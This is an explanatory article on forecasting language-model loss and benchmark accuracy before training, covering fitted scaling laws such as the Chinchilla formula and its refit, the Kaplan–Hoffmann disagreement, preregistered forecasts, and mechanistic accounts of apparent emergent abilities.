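# Predicting a neural network's properties before training: fitted curves and mechanistic explanations

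## What is being predicted, and two ways to predict it

Predicting a neural network's properties before training means using the choices its makers fix in advance to forecast how the trained network will turn out. The best-known case is the average error of a language model, which laboratories estimate for models larger than any they have yet trained. One way to make a forecast is to fit a curve to past training runs or train a predictor on them. The other is to work from an explanation of what produces the property. Both methods can give the same number, and sometimes the same formula, so telling them apart takes some care.

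### A training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the function takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the parameters have random values, so the probabilities are useless. In each of many small training steps, the training program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. A run is one complete training of one network.

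The loss measures how well the network predicts text. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. The loss is the average of these penalties over a body of text, and lower is better. It cannot reach zero, because even a perfect predictor would sometimes be uncertain about the next token. That remaining uncertainty sets a floor, and more data or a larger network can reduce only the part of the loss above it, which is called the excess loss.

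The eight openly available Pythia language models, for example, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, according to Liu and Gore (2026) in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They report that each model was trained for 143,000 steps at about 2 million tokens a step, which is roughly 286 billion tokens per run. A common approximation for a run's compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the largest Pythia model, this is about 2 × 10^22 operations. The makers also saved checkpoints, which are copies of the network from partway through the run. Liu and Gore used 13 checkpoints per model to see how the loss fell between step 128 and the end.

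The training setup is everything the makers of a network fix before the run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task that defines the loss, and the learning rule that turns the loss into parameter updates. The setup also includes hyperparameters, which are numerical settings such as the learning rate (which controls the size of the updates), the batch size, and the width and depth of the network. Simon and colleagues stress that the rules are explicit and experimenters can measure every intermediate value. The difficulty is that so many parts interact. Experimenters can always learn what a setup produces by running it, so a forecast is useful only if it takes fewer resources than the run.

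### Before the run, partway through it, and after it

A prediction made before training can draw on the training setup, other runs and theory. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) built a predictor of this kind in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. It takes a list of a run's settings (parameter count, number of layers, number of training tokens, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and about a dozen more) and predicts the final loss, which can be done before the run starts.

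Partway through a run, the forecaster can look at the run so far as well as its settings. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the settings and the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, and asked them to predict the rest of each curve. People usually make such forecasts to abandon poor runs early. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), for instance, extrapolates the final loss of unfinished runs to choose among settings. In three of four comparisons, this gave a much smaller average error than taking the current loss as the answer.

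A study's title can mislead readers about which kind of forecast it makes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor that, in its tests, used the model's task scores from the first 20% of each run to forecast the remaining 80%. The title suggests a tool for planning runs, because scaling laws are formulas for estimating a run's results from its size and data.

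A third group of studies estimates a network's accuracy from its weights (another name for its parameters) after training, without running it on test data. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites earlier work that did this using only simple statistics of each layer's weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) compares that approach with more elaborate ones that treat the network as a graph. Because these methods need trained weights, they cannot predict how a setup will turn out before training.

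Strictly, only the forecast made before the run is a forecast from the setup. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that requires only that the run be unfinished. The difference matters because the opening of a loss curve provides much of the information needed to predict the rest. Zhao and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect. On loss curves, the best language model, which was given the settings, a description of the experiment and its code, scored 0.66. LC-PFN, a curve fitter given only the opening of the curve, scored 0.62. A predictor used partway through a run can therefore do well without using the setup, so its success is weak evidence that anyone could have made the forecast before the run began.

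### A power law and its exponent

Most forecasts of loss made before a run use a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1 billion tokens and finds an excess loss of 0.80. It then trains another on 16 billion tokens of the same corpus, using a network large enough that its size doesn't limit performance, and finds 0.40. If the relation is a power law, another sixteenfold increase in data, to 256 billion tokens, will halve the excess loss again, to 0.20.

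As a formula, with D for the number of tokens in billions:

excess loss = 0.80 × D^(−0.25)

The exponent, 0.25, sets how fast the output changes with the input. It comes from the two measurements, in which 16 times as many tokens halved the excess loss, since log 2 / log 16 = 0.25. The coefficient, 0.80, is the excess loss at 1 billion tokens. The smaller the exponent, the more data each further reduction takes. At 0.25, lowering the excess loss from 0.20 to 0.10 would mean going from 256 billion tokens to about 4.1 trillion.

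The example treats the floor as known, which makes the forecast easier than it is in practice. A laboratory measures the whole loss, say 2.50 and then 2.10, and has to estimate the floor along with the other constants. If the floor is 1.70, these measurements give the excess losses above, and the forecast for the whole loss at 256 billion tokens is 1.90. If the floor is 1.90, the same measurements give an exponent of about 0.40 and a forecast of 1.97. Two runs are not enough to determine which floor is right, so the laboratory would need at least a third.

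The formula includes the amount of text but not the kind of text, and its exponent was fitted to results from web pages. If the laboratory switches to children's stories, the exponent might be 0.25 again, or 0.15, or 0.35, and the old measurements give no reason to favour any of these. Even if the excess loss at 1 billion tokens stayed at 0.80, the excess loss at 256 billion would be 0.35 with an exponent of 0.15, and 0.11 with an exponent of 0.35. The laboratory must either train new models on the stories and fit again, or have some independent reason to expect a particular exponent.

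Researchers disagree about what that reason would be. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, hold that the exponent depends on measurable properties of the text. They predict 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At those values, a sixteenfold increase in data leaves about 60% of the excess loss for TinyStories and 68% for WikiText. Liu and Gore argue that the exponent for data is close to one third across a wide range of corpora, and that changing the text mainly alters the coefficient. If they are right, the laboratory could keep an exponent when it changes corpus, but the justification would come from their argument about how networks learn, not from the old curve. The laboratory would still lack the new coefficient.

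### Where the constants come from

The invented formula is a fitted curve because somebody chose its constants to match measurements of the property from past runs. A learned predictor does the same job with a neural network, trained on records of past runs until its outputs match the recorded outcomes. It has far more constants than a fitted curve, and nobody has to guess the shape of the relation beforehand. Either is an opaque predictor if it forecasts a property without an explanation of what produces it. A mechanistic prediction derives the forecast from such an explanation, and its inputs are measured separately from the outcome.

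These kinds of prediction differ in where their constants come from, not in whether they use a short formula or a network. An exponent of 0.25 fitted to two loss measurements gives the same forecast as an exponent of 0.25 calculated from the statistics of a corpus, because both go into the same formula. But only the second could have been wrong before anyone trained a model, since the first is fitted to losses from trained models. Using a network somewhere in the procedure doesn't necessarily make a prediction opaque either, because the network can be there to estimate a property of text that is too laborious to count.

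Accuracy does not distinguish the two ways of predicting either. The usual test of a predictor uses held-out runs, which its makers set aside while building it. A harder test is extrapolation, which means predicting outside the range of sizes, data or settings that the past runs covered. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their predictor only on runs of models below 430 million parameters and tested it on 1,109 runs of larger ones. Passing such a test is what most users care about, but an opaque predictor can pass it too, so a pass does not show that the forecast reflects a cause.

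### Three questions to ask of a predictor

How much a successful prediction tells us depends on whether its inputs were measured separately from the outcome. If the exponent came from the loss curve, its agreement with the curve is evidence only beyond the points used for the fit. An exponent calculated from the text alone can fail anywhere along the curve, so agreement is more informative.

Opaque predictors vary a good deal in how well they can predict the effect of changing a cause. A curve fitted only to the number of tokens cannot predict the effect of changing the learning rate. The predictor of Zhang and colleagues can, and there is some reason to trust its predictions, because many of the runs it was trained on came from a project that varied learning rate and batch size while holding the other hyperparameters fixed. It is much less suited to predicting the effect of changing the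 corpus. Its input contains no description of the text, only a tag naming the project that a run came from, which stands in for the data recipe and anything else the list leaves out. A new corpus has no tag, and Zhang and colleagues say that the predictor probably cannot extrapolate to a new dataset or architecture without further training on runs that use it.

The two approaches differ in whether a prediction comes with a statement of where it will fail. Simon and colleagues require any mature theory of learning to state explicitly what it cannot describe. Cagnetta and colleagues do this for their own theory. They argue that more data helps mainly by letting a model use more distant words, so they expect the predicted exponent to stop holding once the usable distance approaches the longest stretch of text the model can take in. They also expect it to fail for shallow networks. A fitted formula,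 by contrast, returns a number for any input. When Hu and colleagues applied two fitted formulas for task accuracy to models with different training data, sizes and architectures, the errors were around four times those on runs that differed only in their random seed, and nothing in the formulas' output indicated this. Error bars help only partly. Hu and colleagues' own network outputs a range meant to contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. That is a good record, but the range shows how large the errors usually are, and a user cannot tell from it which change of setup would make the forecast fail.

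Most real predictors take their constants from more than one kind of source. Zhang and colleagues start from the Chinchilla formula, a fitted power-law curve in parameters and tokens, and train a network to predict the difference between the measured loss and the formula's value. For one run of a 268-million-parameter model, the measured loss was 0.0235 higher than the formula's value, so the network's target is 0.0235. Cagnetta and colleagues derive their exponent from two properties of text. The first is the rate at which the link between two tokens weakens with distance, which they measure by counting tokens in the corpus. The second is the rate at which the next token becomes more predictable as more of the preceding text is known. Counting cannot supply this rate, so they estimate it from the losses of trained language models. Only the first property is therefore measured in a way that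 is fully separate from the outcome. Liu and Gore derive exponents from an account of how networks learn and then fit the coefficients to measured losses.

It is therefore better to ask the three questions about each constant than about the predictor as a whole. If Liu and Gore's account is correct, their exponent for data still holds when the data changes from web pages to children's stories, but their coefficient does not. Somebody would still have to train models on the stories and fit a new coefficient to forecast the loss.

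## Curves fitted to the loss of past runs

To forecast the loss of a large run, a laboratory trains a series of smaller models, called a scaling ladder, fits a formula to their losses and extrapolates it to the larger size. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) describes an early version that Rosenfeld and his co-authors first posted in 2019. They fitted the error of image classifiers and small language models as a function of both model size and data size, and used the smaller configurations to predict the larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) then reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

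### From small runs to a forecast

A ladder starts with a recipe, a set of rules for choosing the depth, width, learning rate and other settings at each model size. The recipe matters because a badly tuned small model has a higher loss than its size requires, and that excess distorts the fitted curve.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report the best-known series of training runs at increasing scale in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Within such a budget, doubling the model's size roughly halves the amount of text it can train on. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its length and took most other settings from earlier work.

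One of their methods finds the best division directly. They fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each. At a given budget, loss is higher if the model is too small to make full use of the text or so large that it is trained on too little text, so a plot of loss against size is U-shaped. They fitted a parabola to each plot to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine lowest points and extended it to larger budgets.

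Another of their methods fits a single formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the floor on the loss, the second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample of text. This is the Chinchilla formula, named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

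Fitting the formula means searching for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two, using a penalty that grows with the square of a small gap but only in proportion to a large one, so that a few odd runs would have little effect on the fit. The search starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the total penalty. It can get stuck in a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from thousands of starting guesses and keep the best result.

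### One forecast, two sets of constants

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed give this forecast:

1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure. Their constants give:

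1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The forecasts differ by about 2%, although the refit has a data exponent of 0.37 rather than 0.28 and a coefficient B five times as large. The totals stay close because the refit's higher floor offsets its data term being less than half the size. As in the earlier two-run example, the floor is hard to separate from the other terms because a ladder measures only the total loss. B is poorly determined even in the refit, with an estimate of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293.

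A forecast can be nearly right even when the constants behind it are wrong, as they were here. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the errors in the published constants to two mistakes. The original paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them, which made the search stop too early. Undoing the rounding closes most of the gap in quality between the original fit and their refit, but the refit still describes the recovered data significantly better.

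The errors in the published constants matter more when someone uses them to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. At the best division, the size term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent, so moving a little compute from size to data leaves the loss unchanged. For Chinchilla, the refit gives 0.028 for both products, which implies that the division was about right. The published constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, in line with their other two methods.

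A 2% difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. If the refit is right, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.94 by increasing model size and data together would take about four and a half times the compute.

Better fitting does not remove the ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four ladders from the literature, starting from 3,125 guesses each time, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. From these they chose the sets whose predictions differed most at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the chosen sets gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from imperfect searching, since the standard fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on an artificial ladder,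 the estimates from two fits with penalties within 1% of the lowest possible still differed 75-fold.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose replacing the single forecast with a range. Their program divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest penalty that any constants in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes where that penalty is higher than the best fit's so far. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats. The same approach gives upper and lower limits on what every near-best fit predicts for the large run, provided the constants lie within the region searched. A wide range means that the runs in the laboratory's ladder are not enough to determine the forecast, which the usual procedure would not show.

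### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and tokens by the same factor, about 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues' advice influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

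Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Laboratories usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and taken the losses of shorter runs from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. Shorter runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing the gap to extrapolation from the early part of training.

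In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the schedule accounts for little of the gap. They reproduced the Kaplan result on two collections of web text, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected the setup in stages. The table gives the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow equally.

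| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan setup reproduced | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which produces the scores for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out. The omission understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, so it changes the slope of the fitted line.

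The second concerns warm-up, the start of a run, when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best run length was close to the length of the warm-up or shorter, so small models needed extra text to get through it. This made the best amount of data look too high at small budgets and appear to rise too slowly as budgets grew.

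The last correction deals mainly with batch size. At about half a million tokens per batch, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one further optimiser setting for each model size, using their own power laws for the first two. At this stage they also went back to a constant learning rate and still got an exponent of about 0.5, so learning-rate decay is not essential to the Hoffmann result.

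A straight line fitted the data almost perfectly at every stage, explaining at least 99.3% of the variation, so the errors could not be detected from the quality of the fit. The errors harmed the smallest models most, and the Kaplan exponent partly measured how this harm shrank as models grew. The effect on predictions increases as the curve is extended further. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for batch size. Extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the unadjusted curve gives a best model size of about 3.8 trillion parameters, more than 50 times the size of Chinchilla.

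A fitted curve therefore depends on conditions that don't appear in its formula. The only variables are N and D, but the constants also reflect how the researchers counted compute and tuned each model. The recommendation to use 20 tokens per parameter also assumes that the goal is to minimise training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Data quality may also matter, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Under such conditions, the advice seems fairly secure. The survey cites *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) as evidence that the result withstands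 sizeable perturbations.

### How close the forecasts have come

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two runs used about the same compute. The published constants give a predicted loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the refitted constants give 2.00 and 1.97, so both sets rank Chinchilla first. Chinchilla did predict text better on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. But the comparison tested which model would be better, not the exact loss, and it used only two large runs. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser, which Hoffmann and colleagues say lowers the loss, so the new division of compute may not explain all of the improvement.

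In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It did not disclose the model's size or training data, so outsiders could not repeat the fit or try other formulas on the same runs.

Marin, an open project for training language models, has since published forecasts that outsiders can check. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026) describes the Delphi ladder, which the team used to forecast the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10^23 operations. The team registered the forecast in advance, so it could not choose a formula after seeing the result. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. This is precise, since a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to about 15% more or less compute on the refitted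 curve near Chinchilla's size.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a second case, a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training. The final loss was lower, so the model was better than predicted, but the difference still counts as an error in the forecast.

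Delphi's accurate forecast is compatible with the wide disagreement Mlodozeniec and Frei found between good fits, even though one of their four ladders appears to be Delphi's. The chosen curve was close to the truth at one point, but other curves that fitted the same small runs could still have missed it. Marin also had an easier problem than fitting all five constants for every combination of model size and amount of data, because its recipe prescribes a configuration for each compute budget and the forecast had to be right only for a run that followed the recipe.

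The forecast also depends on how large the largest run in the fit is. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about a later stage of training, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from the fit. Removing them makes the predictions for bigger runs worse, and when enough are removed the fit fails. Two registered forecasts are too few to give an error rate, and laboratories have little reason to publicise private forecasts that failed.

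### More flexible formulas

In the Chinchilla formula, the loss always falls as the model or the dataset grows, but real curves can bend, level off or turn upwards, for instance when a large network trains repeatedly on a small dataset and starts to memorise it. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this case by training for less than one full pass through their dataset.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) offers a formula made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With a single join, or break, it can be written as:

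y = E + B × x^(−p) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−q × f)

Here y is the loss or error and x is the quantity that varies, such as the number of tokens. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the part of y above the floor falls with exponent p. The exponent becomes p + q when x is far above d. The curve therefore bends around d, and f sets how sharp the bend is. A negative q makes the curve flatten or even rise after the bend.

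Each further break adds three constants. With enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, as the paper acknowledges, so a close fit to past runs is very weak evidence that it will predict new ones. The paper therefore relies on extrapolation tests, where it reports accurate results, usually with few breaks. But no fitting procedure can find a bend that begins beyond the largest run in the ladder, because the bend doesn't affect the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that formulas of this kind predict reasonably well, but that a single best fit doesn't show how uncertain the extrapolation is.

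Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken formula to several inputs, including parameters, dataset size, training steps and hyperparameters. They add terms for the limit that each input sets on performance, and opposing terms that let the loss rise again when the network overfits or the learning rate is too high. Their formula can describe the effect of changing a setting that the Chinchilla formula leaves out. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than rival formulas across a varied set of tasks. In one example, it extrapolates ten times beyond the fitted data in several inputs at once.

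The drawback is the number of constants to fit. A break that involves three inputs adds five: an exponent for each input, a position and a sharpness. The user must also decide how many breaks to allow and which inputs each term should contain, and each choice can produce a curve that fits the past runs well without capturing how the loss depends on the inputs. The ladder of training runs also has to vary each input enough to reveal its effect, which requires more runs.

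Other comparisons suggest that extra constants help only if they capture a real pattern in the runs. Wizwand's second-hand table *Scaling-law extrapolation on Gadre grid high-C holdout* (2026) lists errors in predicting runs that used more compute than those used for fitting. The typical error is about 4% for the Chinchilla formula and 11% for a broken power law with two breaks, which has more constants.

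*Skaling* (2026) makes a smaller change, keeping separate exponents for size and data, as in the Chinchilla formula, but letting the two interact, as in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. On one full grid of runs, this roughly halved the Chinchilla formula's error within the fitted range but barely reduced its error on the most distant runs (from 2.46 to 2.32 on the paper's scale). With an L-shaped set of runs from the same source, the error on the most distant runs fell from 9.82 to 1.57. The Chinchilla formula's error on distant runs was four times as large with the L-shaped set as with the full grid, so its accuracy depended heavily on which small models were trained.

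## Curves fitted to performance on tasks

Laboratories use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with a scoring rule, to measure how many questions a finished model answers correctly. A forecast of loss does not provide benchmark scores. They are harder to forecast than loss, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The first is a fit from compute to loss, as in the previous section. The second is a fit from loss to accuracy, usually with an S-shaped curve, because weak models guess and strong ones approach a ceiling:

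accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L0)))

L is the loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the ceiling. The curve is steepest at the loss L0, and k sets how steep it is. The curve takes loss as its input because models with equal losses tend to perform about equally well on tasks, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) cite several studies that found this, though they themselves dispute how far it holds.

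The second step can enlarge an error from the first. For example, an invented four-choice benchmark might have b = 0.25, a = 0.70, L0 = 2.0 and k = 10. The two sets of Chinchilla constants discussed earlier gave losses of 1.94 and 1.97 for the same model. On this curve, those losses correspond to accuracies of 70% and 65%, so a 2% difference in loss becomes a difference of five percentage points in accuracy. Near a loss of 2.5, where the curve is almost flat, the same gap of 0.03 would change the predicted accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to errors in loss where accuracy is changing fastest, which is also where a laboratory would most want a forecast.

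The second step adds its own errors. Hu and colleagues compared logistic curves with their neural predictor and gave the curves the true loss at every point, so the first step could not contribute any error. The curves' accuracy forecasts were still wrong by 3.56 points on average.

### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave loss out and fit accuracy directly to compute:

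−log Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. If a model scores 28% on a four-choice test, models trained with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times as much compute would score 40%, 59%, 75% and 86%. The gains grow and then shrink, so a power law with two constants can produce an S-shaped curve.

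To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A broken power law with one break did slightly worse, with an average error of 2.5 points.

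In a separate comparison, the direct power law was wrong by 1.5 points on average and the two-step method with a logistic curve by 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors compounding between the steps. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because the logistic curve has the wrong shape. In their averages, the two-step curves also fit the smaller runs slightly less well than the direct power law did, and Hu and colleagues' result suggests that the second step alone can cause errors of several points.

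The basic formula applies only to models trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters, here 20. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a version with separate terms for model size and data, like the Chinchilla formula without its floor. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest budgets and models trained on 160 tokens per parameter.

### Why one study finds order and another does not

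These results seem to contradict Lourie, Hu and Cho, who re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve relating loss to performance. On the other 28, performance fell as the models improved, rose and fell, varied too erratically to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed suddenly.

They also found that small changes in setup could alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide, another collection of models. The two projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues left out one further task because the evaluation software listed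 wrong answers as correct.

The fitted curve also depends on the text used to measure the loss. One comparison used models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4 text, both groups fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better. A likely explanation is that C4 trains a model little on code, so its loss on code is high for its ability in English. This moves its point along the horizontal axis without changing its test score.

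The designs of the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing models from earlier projects | 130 new runs with one recipe, up to 17 billion parameters |
| Accuracy predicted from | Loss | Compute |
| Tasks | 46, including unusual ones | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Results near chance | Included | Left out of the fit |
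| Test | Whether a simple curve describes the results | Error on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute |

The treatment of near-chance results probably explains much of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were noisy. This removes the flat stretch before a sudden climb, which makes such a task look unpredictable. The rule is sensible for fitting a curve, but a laboratory that follows it cannot make a forecast until some of its small models pass that threshold. They acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some level of compute, which differs between tasks. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on only eight of the twelve benchmarks rose more than ten points above chance, and they fitted the formula to those eight.

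Predictions are also more accurate when the models share a training recipe. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted performance directly to compute and prompt length, using versions of two Llama 2 models. For the largest Llama 2 model, which took about five times the compute, the prediction errors on three kinds of task were between 0.2 and 3.1 points. The errors were mostly larger for models from other families, reaching 26 points for one small Gemma model on common-sense questions. But mixed recipes cannot fully explain irregular scaling, since Lourie and colleagues report it on most tasks even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stay the same.

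Some of the irregularity may come from poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the losses of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they found no reliable power law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to their hyperparameters than larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that forecasts of task performance have this problem too and add to it, although their experiment measured only loss.

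The two findings are therefore compatible. If a laboratory keeps its recipe fixed and its small models already do better than chance on a popular benchmark, it has good reason to expect a usable forecast for models trained with a few times more compute. That is a much smaller gap than the 300-fold one in Marin's Delphi forecast of loss. For a task that none of the laboratory's models can do yet, the 39% figure is the better guide, though it may be too high.

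### Scoring that hides gradual progress

Researchers have traced some of these failures to specific causes. Such an explanation is mechanistic even if it does not produce a forecast, because it shows what a forecaster would need to measure.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the sudden improvements seen as models get larger come from the scoring rule, because a rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady progress.

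Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, and a model has the same chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then the token accuracy raised to the tenth power. In the table, each model has ten times the compute of the one before.

| Model | Token accuracy | Perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
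| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

On a test of 100 questions, models 1 and 2 would each probably score zero and model 3 would get about three right. Those scores alone would give a forecaster little reason to expect 35 from model 5. But token accuracy rises by ten points from each model to the next, so a forecaster who measured it in the first three models could extend the line to 90% for model 5 and calculate the 35% from the scoring rule.

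That forecast is based on the cause of the jump. The same account also predicts that longer answers should give sharper jumps, which a curve fitted to the scores could not predict. A model with 90% token accuracy would get 59% of five-token answers entirely right but only 12% of twenty-token answers.

The calculation is less reliable when questions differ in difficulty. If a model always gets every token right on half the questions and has 60% token accuracy on the rest, its average token accuracy is 80%, the same as model 4's, but it would answer about 50% of the questions perfectly rather than 11%. A smooth average may therefore be easy to forecast and still not show the score that people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an example from a word-unscrambling task. Token edit distance, the number of changes needed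 to turn a model's answer into the right one, did not separate easy questions from hard ones well and was only weakly related to the number of perfect answers.

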